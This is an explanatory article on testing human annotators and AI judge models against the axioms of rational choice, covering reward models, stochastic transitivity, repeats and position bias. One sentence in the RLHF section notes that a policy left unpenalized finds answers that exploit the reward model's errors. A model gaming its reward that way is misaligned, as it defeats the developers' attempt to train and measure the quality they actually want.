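# Testing human annotators and AI judges against the axioms of rational choice

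## Preference labelers and the axioms of rational choice

A preference label records a judgment that one of two answers to the same question is better. Developers of language models collect these labels in large numbers and use them to train and rank chatbots. A *labeler* is whoever gives the label. Some labelers are people, usually called annotators, and a growing number are language models, called judge models.

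Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1930s. They worked out the axioms of rational choice, a set of conditions that a person's choices must satisfy if they come from one stable ranking. Each axiom requires choices to be consistent with each other but doesn't specify which choice is right, so a researcher can check a labeler against the axioms without an answer key. This check is called an axiom test.

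### From one label to a trained model

In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets, and the other wrote something looser and a little wry. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. Lambert argues that developers turn to preferences in such cases, where no test or proof can show which response is better.

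A labeler who sees the two poems side by side marks which is better, often on a graded scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in some early work, that has no midpoint and so forces the labeler to prefer one poem. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. A "chosen" poem may still be bad, because the label means only that it was judged better than the other.

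The next step is to train a reward model on many such records. Engineers take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer, and adjust the whole model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model can then score answers that no labeler has seen. In the last step, the chatbot, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because without it the policy finds answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy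 on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula for how labelers choose.

A judge model can replace the annotator without any change to the later steps. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a short list of written principles, replacing human labels for harmlessness. Later work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) used an off-the-shelf model as the labeler. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) summarizes findings that RLAIF performed about as well as human feedback on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue, but that judges of harmfulness can fall close to chance on unfamiliar text from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior).

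Price explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Judge models now do most of the routine scoring of model outputs. For training data, academic studies find synthetic preferences about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People also still create the benchmarks and reference labels that automated scoring relies on. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and AI labels went into the latest models.

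In a small experiment in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge model compared 382 pairs of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers used this as an axiom test and discarded the pairs on which the two verdicts disagreed, about a fifth of the total. They then trained a small language model directly on the judge's verdicts for 240 of the remaining 307 pairs, using DPO without a reward model.

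### Preference relations and utility

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain inflation, and a labeler compares three answers, one concise, one detailed and one chatty. A *preference relation* lists, for each pair, whether the labeler finds one answer at least as good as the other. The preference is strict if this holds in only one direction, and the labeler is indifferent if it holds in both.

*Completeness* requires that a labeler shown any two answers, such as the concise and the detailed explanation, either prefer one or find them equally good. Collins, in *Rationality*, distinguishes indifference, where one would be happy to let a coin toss decide, from an inability to compare. Labeling forms rarely distinguish the two. A scale without a tie forces every labeler to choose, and a tie button records indifference and inability to compare as the same answer, so the form imposes completeness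 more than it tests it.

*Transitivity* requires that a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. For example, a labeler who prefers a concise answer to a detailed one, and the detailed answer to a chatty one, must also prefer the concise answer to the chatty one. A labeler who instead picks the chatty answer over the concise one has produced a circular triad, in which each answer beats one of the others and loses to the other.

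These two axioms matter because, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states, a relation on a finite set can be represented by a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. A utility function gives each option a number, with A's number at least as high as B's exactly when the labeler finds A at least as good as B. To construct one, let each answer's utility be the count of answers, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If the labeler prefers concise to detailed and detailed to chatty, the counts are 3, 2 and 1. Transitivity makes this work in general. If A is at least as good as B, then A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be smaller. If A is strictly better, its count is larger because it includes A itself and B's does not.

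The construction fails for a circular triad. Every answer has a count of 2, which would mean the labeler is indifferent among them, but the labeler strictly preferred one answer in each pair. No other numbering works either, because the first number would have to exceed the second, the second the third, and the third the first.

The classic argument that intransitivity is a defect is the money pump. In Collins's version, someone with circular preferences starts with option C and $20, pays a dollar to trade up to B, another to trade up to A, and a third to get back to C, ending with C and $17. Labelers don't trade, so the argument applies less to labeling than to markets. The more immediate problem is that a reward model must assign each answer one number, and no set of numbers can match all three preferences in a circular triad.

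The theorem gives only an order. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 could just as well be 100, 2 and 1, since any increasing transformation represents the same preferences. An order is not enough for a reward model, where the gaps between scores also have meaning.

### Places, menus and added options

A preference relation holds between answers, regardless of where they appear on the screen. Real labelers see each answer in a position, so a test must state an assumption that the theory leaves implicit. *Order symmetry* requires the verdict on two answers to stay the same when their positions are swapped. If a judge model picks the concise explanation when it comes first, it must also pick it when it comes second. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) expresses this as a condition on scores, where reversing the pair should reverse the sign of the verdict. A labeler that fails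 this test has no settled preference between the two answers, and at best has one between answers in particular positions.

The next axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), requires that adding a third option does not change the preference between the first two. If a labeler picks the concise explanation over the detailed one, adding the chatty one must not make the labeler switch to the detailed one. The labeler may switch to the chatty one if it is the best of the three. Lecture slides from Columbia University express the same idea in terms of the *menu*, the set of options shown together, by requiring that an option chosen from a large menu still be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it.

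That version assumes the labeler always chooses the same way. For labelers whose choices vary, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 a version about probabilities, in which adding an option leaves the *ratio* of the first two options' choice probabilities unchanged:

P(A from {A, B}) / P(B from {A, B}) = P(A from {A, B, C}) / P(B from {A, B, C})

Suppose a labeler picks a concise answer over a detailed one 60% of the time, a ratio of 3 to 2. If a chatty answer is added and takes half of all choices, Luce's form of the axiom requires the other two to keep that ratio, so concise must get 30% and detailed 20%. This is stricter than requiring only that concise still beat detailed. If the chatty answer drew its support mostly from the detailed one, concise would still beat detailed with or without it, but the ratio would change and the labeler would fail Luce's test.

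A labeler can violate Luce's choice axiom for sensible reasons. *Preferences and How to Learn Them* describes the standard example, the "red bus/blue bus" problem, in which the added option differs from an existing one only in surface detail. Suppose a labeler chooses a concise answer half the time and a detailed answer the other half, and then a light paraphrase of the detailed answer is added. A labeler who cares only about substance would still choose the concise answer half the time and split the other half between the two detailed ones. Under Luce's model, if the two detailed answers are equally good, each of the three answers should be chosen a third of the time, so adding a near-duplicate of the detailed answer lowers the concise answer's share from a half to a third.

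The *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that if a labeler chooses A when B is available, then A must be an equally acceptable choice whenever the labeler chooses B with A available. A labeler who picks the concise explanation from {concise, detailed, chatty} and then accepts only the detailed one from {concise, detailed, bulleted} breaks the axiom. *Theory of Choice* shows that, for a finite set of options, choices from every possible menu come from some complete and transitive preference relation if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom. The axiom assumes that the labeler learns nothing from the menu, which is restrictive in labeling because a third answer may point out an error that the labeler missed in the first.

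Most preference data contain only pairs, and two different pairs share at most one answer, so a choice from one cannot violate the weak axiom given a choice from the other. A labeler can therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A without violating the axiom. If the labeler also chooses from all three answers together, that choice must violate it, because whichever answer the labeler picks has lost to another in a pair. When the data contain only pairs, transitivity needs a separate test. Economists addressed the same gap with stronger axioms that follow chains of choices, including the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which applies to choices made under a budget.

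IIA is easily confused with the *independence axiom* of expected-utility theory, which is about lotteries. A chatbot is a lottery because each prompt draws one answer from many possible ones. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes the axiom as requiring that a preference for system X over system Y survive when each is mixed with a third system Z in the same proportion. The paper shows that this can fail when Z sometimes produces offensive text, because both mixtures may then be unusable, leaving a labeler who prefers X to Y indifferent between the mixtures. IIA concerns adding a third option alongside the existing two, whereas the independence axiom concerns mixing a third option into both of them. A labeler can satisfy either axiom and violate the other.

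### The Bradley–Terry model

Between labels and reward models stands a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, r, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Lambert explains that engineers fit a reward model by choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimizing −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the data. The penalty for a pair is about 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.13 when the chosen one leads by 2, and 2.13 when it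 trails by 2.

This formula already implies several of the axioms. Order symmetry holds because the reward model scores each answer separately and has no input for its position on the screen. Swapping A and B changes the sign of the difference between their scores, and the two probabilities still add up to one.

Transitivity holds because scores are ordinary numbers, so if r(A) exceeds r(B) and r(B) exceeds r(C), then r(A) exceeds r(C). The Bradley–Terry model also requires more than transitivity. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. With ten answers, the model has to produce all 45 pairwise probabilities from nine free numbers. Rawat therefore calls Bradley–Terry consistency strictly stronger than GARP. The model allows for noisy choice, so an occasional circular triad does not refute it. *Multiple latent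 orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) observes that existing work tends to treat every intransitivity in a language model's choices as this kind of noise around a single ranking, and disputes that assumption.

Luce's IIA applies when the model is extended to menus of three or more answers. The probability that the labeler chooses a given answer is then exp(r) for that answer, divided by the sum of exp(r) over the menu. The sum cancels in the ratio of two such probabilities, leaving exp(r(A) − r(B)), which does not depend on the other answers on the menu. Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* therefore lists IIA among the assumptions of Bradley–Terry. Pairwise labels cannot test this assumption, because the menu always has just two answers. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that the assumption can nonetheless give the policy incentives that conflict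 with what people prefer.

A reward model has these properties whether or not the labeler does. If a labeler prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a model fitted to those choices still gives each answer a single score, and those scores look like any others.

### Testing without an answer key

The usual way to check a labeler is to compare its verdicts with correct ones. The goldfish poems have no correct verdicts, and a long proof or a large piece of software may have one that no available person can supply. Agreement with other labelers is a common substitute, but it requires a second set of labels and is affected by those labelers' mistakes. An axiom test needs only more choices from the same labeler. If a judge model prefers proof A when the two proofs are shown in one order and proof B when the order is reversed, and one proof really is better, then one of those verdicts is wrong.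 The tester can learn this without being able to understand either proof. Such tests are also easy to run on judge models, which can answer the same question a thousand times.

Interpreting a passed test requires distinguishing three properties. *Repeatability* means that the labeler gives the same verdict when the same question is repeated in the same form. *Coherence* means that verdicts on different questions fit together as the axioms require. *Validity* means that the labels measure the quality they are meant to measure. A judge model that always picks the answer on the left is perfectly repeatable but fails order symmetry on every pair. An annotator who has a firm ranking but often misclicks is less repeatable, even though a single ranking underlies the choices; as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out, variable choices are not in themselves irrational. A judge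 that always prefers the answer with more words satisfies every axiom about answers and menus given above but measures only length. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias, which suggests that judge models may do better on repeatability than on validity. However, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any gap between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and the human one. By that definition, a judge that had faithfully learned its annotators' weakness for flattery would be unbiased.

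## Designing a test that separates inconsistency from noise

An annotator who has a firm ranking of ten answers but picks the wrong one in a tenth of comparisons, through haste or a slip of the mouse, will look intransitive. Three answers form a circular triad if the annotator errs only when comparing the best and worst of them (a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or errs on both other pairs but not on that one (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). The total chance is 9%, and ten answers form 120 triples, so a test would find about 11 circular triads from these errors alone.

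The axioms describe fixed preferences and make no allowance for choices that vary. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober warn in *Transitivity of Preferences* against mistaking variable choices for preferences that break an axiom. A tester who collects only one judgment per pair cannot tell the two apart. A test that separates them depends on several decisions the tester makes before collecting labels.

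### One labeler or a crowd

Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B and C. One ranks them ABC, another BCA and the last CAB. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A tester who pools the three annotators' labels and treats them as the work of one labeler will therefore find a transitivity violation even though each annotator was consistent.

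One person can also produce Condorcet's cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a dissertation adviser who always picks whichever of two meeting places is nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the meeting places differently each day, and over many meetings her choices form the cycle. An annotator could do the same by caring most about accuracy in one session, brevity in the next and tone in another.

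Pooling choices can also hide inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five language models on 12 sets of moral choices each. When the researchers averaged each model's sets, four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking, but those rankings matched none of the individual sets.

*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) shows that a majority vote over three transitive components can reproduce any pairwise probabilities among three options, including strong cycles. Majority votes among annotators or judge models can therefore be cyclic even if each one is transitive. To learn whether annotators have coherent preferences, a tester must analyze them one at a time. But a reward model trained on pooled labels has to fit the pooled choices, so a cycle in the majority still matters there.

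### What a transitive but variable labeler would do

The next step is to choose a null model, which describes the choices expected from a labeler that satisfies the axiom. Transitivity has several candidate null models. P(AB) is the probability that the labeler chooses A over B.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least 1/2, then P(AC) is also at least 1/2. It treats a preference as whatever the labeler chooses most of the time.

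In the same situation, *strong stochastic transitivity* requires P(AC) to be at least the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between odors, also lists a moderate version, in which P(AC) need only be at least the smaller of the two.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong version, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Makhijani and Ugander prove that the weak version holds for any model that adds independent noise of the same kind to fixed scores. It can fail if some scores are noisier than others. Their example is four dice with unusual numbers on their faces. Each die beats the next two thirds of the time, and the last beats the first just as often.

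The *triangle inequality* comes from a different picture, the mixture model, in which the labeler has a transitive ranking at every moment but may switch between rankings. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". An average over rankings cannot exceed that limit, so

P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2

The same limit applies to the opposite cycle. Condorcet's mixture violates weak stochastic transitivity but does not exceed the limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 is exactly 2.

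Regenwetter and colleagues contrast their adviser with a colleague who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The colleague's choices look more orderly than the adviser's and pass the weak test. But no mixture of rankings can produce them, because any mixture that matches the first two rates must place A over C at least 80% of the time.

| Labeler | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(CA) | Weak | Strong | Sum | Triangle inequality |
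|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, gaps of 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | passes | passes | 1.58 | passes |
| Condorcet mixture | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | fails | fails | 2.00 | passes |
| The adviser's colleague | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | passes | fails | 2.10 | fails |
| Fixed cycle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | fails | fails | 3.00 | fails |
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | passes | passes | 1.50 | passes |

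Weak stochastic transitivity suits a labeler who has one ranking and occasionally slips. The triangle inequality is meant for a labeler who switches between several rankings but never slips. The adviser's colleague could have a single ranking and still fail the triangle inequality by slipping on 10% of the choices for two pairs and 30% for the third, so failing it does not by itself prove intransitive preferences. To find out whether a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent the labels, the tester should require at least strong stochastic transitivity. A labeler who flips coins would pass all of these tests, so a pass means little until the tester has shown that the labeler prefers some answers to others.

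A transitivity test with few options is easy to pass by luck. Of the eight ways to answer the three forced comparisons among three options, only two are circular. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) warn that random procedures applied to three options yield few cycles, so a low count does not prove stable preferences. With seven options, only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices are transitive, so the test is much harder to pass by luck.

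The triangle inequalities fully describe mixtures of rankings only for up to five options, so larger sets also need more elaborate checks. For its seven moral principles, *Do large language models rank moral values?* listed all 5,040 possible rankings and checked by computer whether a weighted average of them could match the observed probabilities.

The tester should check all the inequalities together, because five options give 20 triangle inequalities and testing each one separately would multiply the false alarms. Standard significance tests can also mislead when a null model consists of inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues recount that a reanalysis of psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on intransitive choice, using the correct statistical distribution, left only one of his violations significant. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*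 (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) instead uses a Bayes factor, which compares how well a transitive model and an unrestricted one predict the data. The paper treats a value above 3.16 as evidence for transitivity, a value below 0.316 as evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Counting circular triads is simpler, but the count is a poor measure of how far a labeler is from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues take a ranking of 102 options and reverse a single pair, which creates one circular triad if the two options are two places apart and 100 if they are the top and bottom options. A useful additional measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses as its score.

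### Repeats

To estimate P(AB), the tester needs the same labeler to compare A and B many times without one comparison influencing the next. People remember their answers, so Tversky's main experiment put decoy questions between the repeats. Eight students chose between every pair of five gambles 20 times. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used 15 repeats per pair and the triangle inequalities to show that the choices of people with damage to one brain region varied but were still transitive.

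Assuming independence also simplifies the statistics. For five options, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, count 1,023 free parameters if answers to different pairs may depend on each other, and only 10 if they are independent. But this assumption can hide a cycle. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half of the sessions, and the reverse in the other half, chooses each option in every pair 50% of the time. The totals look like coin flips and pass every test in the table. The tester should therefore keep each session's full set of choices as well as the totals.

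A tester can keep a language model from remembering its earlier choices by opening a fresh context for every comparison. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested the effect of memory by showing 12 models their last ten choices before each new question about gambles. Out of 30 combinations of gambles and question formats, the average number that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1, and the results varied widely with the order of the questions.

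With a model, the tester can also read P(AB) directly, without repeating the question. Before generating each token (a unit of text), the model computes a probability for every possible one. If the instructions ask for "1" or "2", the probabilities of those two tokens give P(AB). These probabilities capture the model's leaning before any reasoning, and some providers do not release them. If a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the tester must sample complete answers.

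Many developers run judges at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. A 51% preference and a 99% preference then produce the same verdict every time, and repeating the question mostly measures numerical variation in the provider's systems. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict on the pair. At temperature zero, the rate was 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

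For a judge that will run at temperature zero, token probabilities or samples at temperature 1 are more informative than repeats. The tester has to state the temperature, because it can change the result. For example, a judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with a probability of 73% each at temperature 1. These probabilities add up to 2.19, so the judge fails the triangle inequality. At temperature 2, each probability drops to 62% and the sum to 1.87, so the judge passes. Its preferences still form a cycle, so it fails the weak test at both temperatures. Song and colleagues found that passes on the mixture model rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30 as they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, and they attribute the rise to probabilities moving towards 50%.

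Yagubyan also randomized the order of the two answers on each repeat, so the 13.6% may combine randomness with position bias. A judge that picks A 70% of the time in either position picks A as often on average as one that picks it every time it comes first and 40% of the time it comes second. The tester can distinguish them by running each order equally often and tallying the results separately.

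The number of repeats depends on how slight a preference the tester wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of strength p), the usual approximation is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split takes about 190 independent trials. A 70% preference takes only about 47, and a 55% preference nearly 800. With Tversky's 20 repeats, a person has to choose the same option at least 15 times for the result to be significant, and someone with a true 60% preference does that only about one time in eight.

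Confirming a cycle is harder still, since it requires showing that all three preferences exceed 50%. If each has an 80% chance of detection, the chance of detecting all three is 51%. Raising that to 80% takes about 290 trials per pair when each preference is 60%.

Five answers make ten pairs, so running 190 trials on each pair takes 1,900 comparisons. A judge model can do this for under $20, at less than a cent per label. An annotator who takes 30 seconds per comparison would need about 16 hours, so tests on people can usually detect only strong preferences. Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how a judge reacts to other wordings. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

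### Ties and refusals

When labelers must pick a winner between answers they find equally good, their choices add noise. If a labeler flips a coin for each pair among three equally good answers, the choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. A tie option prevents these cycles if the labeler uses it. Yagubyan's judges could declare a tie but usually named a winner, even though their separate scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

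A tie button also adds ways to violate transitivity. Three comparisons with three possible verdicts each have 27 patterns, of which 14 violate transitivity. Two of these are cycles, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts the other 12, in which A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C, or A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie. A labeler who presses buttons at random would violate transitivity on 52% of triples, compared with 25% under forced choice, so violation rates from the two formats are not comparable.

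Some violations that involve ties are also reasonable. A labeler may overlook the small differences between A and B and between B and C, yet notice the larger difference between A and C. The tester should report such cases separately from full circles. When ties are allowed, P(CA) no longer equals 1 − P(AC), so the triangle inequality must be written as P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

Refusals need a separate category from ties, because a judge that declines to compare two answers has not called them equal. If a judge refuses 10% of pairs at random, about 27% of triples lose at least one comparison. Refusals may instead cluster on sensitive questions, in which case dropping the affected triples would leave an unrepresentative set. The tester can bound the violation rate by calculating it twice, once with the missing verdicts filled in to produce the fewest violations and once to produce the most.

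Token probabilities can conceal refusals, because the tester usually rescales the probabilities of the two permitted labels to add up to 100%. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* this made little difference, since the two labels held on average at least 98% of the probability in every model. A much lower share would suggest that the model would often have given some other answer.

### Close and distant pairs

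Measured consistency can depend as much on which answers are compared as on which labeler compares them. Yagubyan deliberately used pairs of strong answers. On 14 of the 29 questions, only 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. With nine pairs like those in the first group for every one like those in the second, the rate for the same judges would have been 5%. With the opposite mix, it would have been 22%.

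Yagubyan sorted the questions by instability, so the sorting produced part of the contrast. Showing that closeness causes instability requires a separate measure of the gap between two answers, such as scores from other labelers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found more intransitivity among items close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency figures often matter least for recovering a ranking.

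Even without noise, whether preferences form a cycle can depend on how far apart the items' scores are. Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* splits preference strength into a part that follows from scores and a cyclic part. Suppose the scores put A ahead of B by s points and B ahead of C by s, and the cyclic part adds one point to A over B, B over C, and C over A. A then leads B by s + 1, B leads C by s + 1, and A leads C by 2s − 1, so the preferences form a cycle only when s is less than 1/2.

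- With s = 0.25, A trails C by half a point, and the preferences form a cycle.
- With s = 1, A leads C by one point and the other leads are two points. The ranking is transitive, but the preferences fail the strong version.
- With s = 3, A leads C by five points and the other leads are four, so the preferences pass the strong version too.

The cyclic pull is the same in all three cases. A test built only from distant pairs would miss it.

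Some cycles appear only when a test includes both close and distant pairs. In one of Tversky's sets, each gamble had a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before and a prize 25 cents smaller. Someone who ignores small differences in odds will choose the larger prize when comparing adjacent gambles but the better odds when comparing gambles several steps apart, which creates a cycle. A tester could build a similar series of chatbot answers, each slightly better written and slightly less accurate than the last.

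More cycles in the predicted direction than in the opposite one are not enough to confirm such a rule, because the careless annotator with a 10% slip rate already produces cycles in one direction nine times as often as in the other (8.1% of triples against 0.9%).

### A shared protocol

The tests of order symmetry, transitivity, IIA and revealed preference can all follow the same steps.

1. Specify the labeler as one person, or as one model version with fixed instructions, temperature and reasoning settings. Analyze each labeler separately before pooling.
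2. Choose the null model, the definition of a violation and the number of repeats before collecting labels.
3. Use at least five answers per prompt where the budget allows. Have other labelers score them, include both close and distant pairs, and publish the mix.
4. Show each menu equally often in each order. Give a model a fresh context every time, and separate a person's repeats with unrelated questions.
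5. Repeat some questions with nothing changed, including the order, to measure the labeler's ordinary rate of disagreement with itself.
6. Offer a tie unless the labels under study come from forced choices, and record refusals separately.
7. Test all the constraints jointly and allow an inconclusive result. Compare the violations with those of two simulated labelers, one that flips coins and one that has a fixed ranking and slips often enough to match the disagreement measured in step 5.

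## Testing whether a verdict survives a change of order

Order symmetry takes less data to test than the other axioms, since it needs only two answers and two comparisons. The tester shows answer X followed by answer Y, then Y followed by X in a fresh context, and asks the same question both times. A labeler who replies "the first one" both times has chosen X and then Y, so the tester must convert each reply from a position to the answer shown there. If the labeler chose different answers, the pair has flipped, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip.

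The tester should also randomize which answer starts in first place. CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, always puts the better answer first. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that a judge biased towards the first answer then looks accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found the same problem in the benchmark RewardBench, where the standard loading code puts every preferred answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score.

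Tie-breaking rules can mislead too. Three of the models that Lukassen and colleagues tested return the first option whenever they rate both at exactly 50%. Counting those replies as votes would wrongly suggest that the models favor whichever option is listed first.

### Measuring the pull

Suppose a judge compares X and Y once in each order and must name a winner each time. It picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 60% of the time when X comes second. The two comparisons can end in four ways.

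| | X wins from second place (60%) | X loses from second place (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| X wins from first place (80%) | X both times: 48% | First place both times: 32% |
| X loses from first place (20%) | Second place both times: 12% | Y both times: 8% |

The flip rate is 32% + 12% = 44%, and about 73% of the flips favor first place. The difference between 32% and 12% is 20 points, which is also the difference between X's two winning rates. This is true in general. If X wins with probability p from first place and q from second place, then

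p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

Random errors therefore cancel out in this signed difference, but so do opposite order effects on different pairs. A judge could score zero across a whole dataset and still depend heavily on order.

An order term, b, expresses the pull on the same scale as Bradley–Terry scores. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and the model is

logit P(X wins) = score gap + b, when X comes first

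logit P(X wins) = score gap − b, when X comes second

A positive b means the judge favours the answer shown first. Half the sum of the two logits gives the score gap, and half their difference gives b. In the example the logits are 1.39 and 0.41, so the score gap is 0.90 and b is 0.49. With b at 0.49, the judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that showing both orders separates the score gap from b, whereas one order gives only their sum.

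The same order term affects close pairs much more than distant ones. With b at 0.49, moving X from second place to first raises its winning rate by 24 points if the answers are equally good, but by only 5 points if X leads by 3. The flip rate therefore depends on the mix of close and distant pairs in the test, while the order term should not, as long as the model holds.

### Subtracting ordinary inconsistency

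Some flips come from the judge's ordinary inconsistency, which the tester measures with same-order repeats. If the trials are independent, two runs with X first disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with X second disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of the two is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

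Suppose a judge picks response A with probability p = 0.8 in one order and q = 0.6 in the other. Its verdicts disagree 44% of the time when the order is swapped and, averaged over the two orders, 40% of the time when the same order is repeated. The difference is 4 percentage points, which equals (p − q)². The judge's usual inconsistency therefore accounts for ten of every eleven disagreements between swapped trials, and a tester who reported the full 44% as position bias would greatly overstate it.

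Squaring the shift in winning rates makes small effects hard to see in the excess. A 20-point shift is large enough to matter, yet it adds only 4 points to the flip rate. An excess of 1 point could mean a 10-point shift on every pair, or a complete reversal on one pair in a hundred. The tester should therefore report the signed difference p − q alongside the excess.

Lukassen and colleagues made this correction by sending each original prompt twice and the swapped version once, then subtracting the disagreement rate between the two identical prompts from the rate between the original and swapped prompts. They also show that the difference can understate the share of verdicts that a swap reverses but cannot overstate it, because a chance reversal sometimes undoes one that the swap caused.

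### Recent results for judge models

The judges in that study compared 439 pairs of answers to questions ranging from code to role play. For each pair, they had to write a short explanation and then name a winner. Two models from 2024 strongly favoured the answer shown first, with an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. For five models from 2026, the excess was between 1 and 6 points, and the study reports no position bias in any of them.

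That conclusion depends on a threshold, because Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points. Four of the five effects were statistically significant, and the intervals for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B extend up to 9 and 10 points. Each of those two models changed about 15% of its verdicts after a swap, compared with about 9% when given the same prompt again. These results are evidence of a small effect.

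The study mainly tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of 8 to 24 points, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Five favoured the option shown second.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. The judges rated each pair on five criteria, such as relevance and naturalness, and could declare a tie. On average, they preferred whichever item came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. When the order was swapped, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same. The study did not repeat pairs in the same order, so ordinary inconsistency may account for many of the changed verdicts, but it cannot explain the gap between 15.0% and 4.2%.

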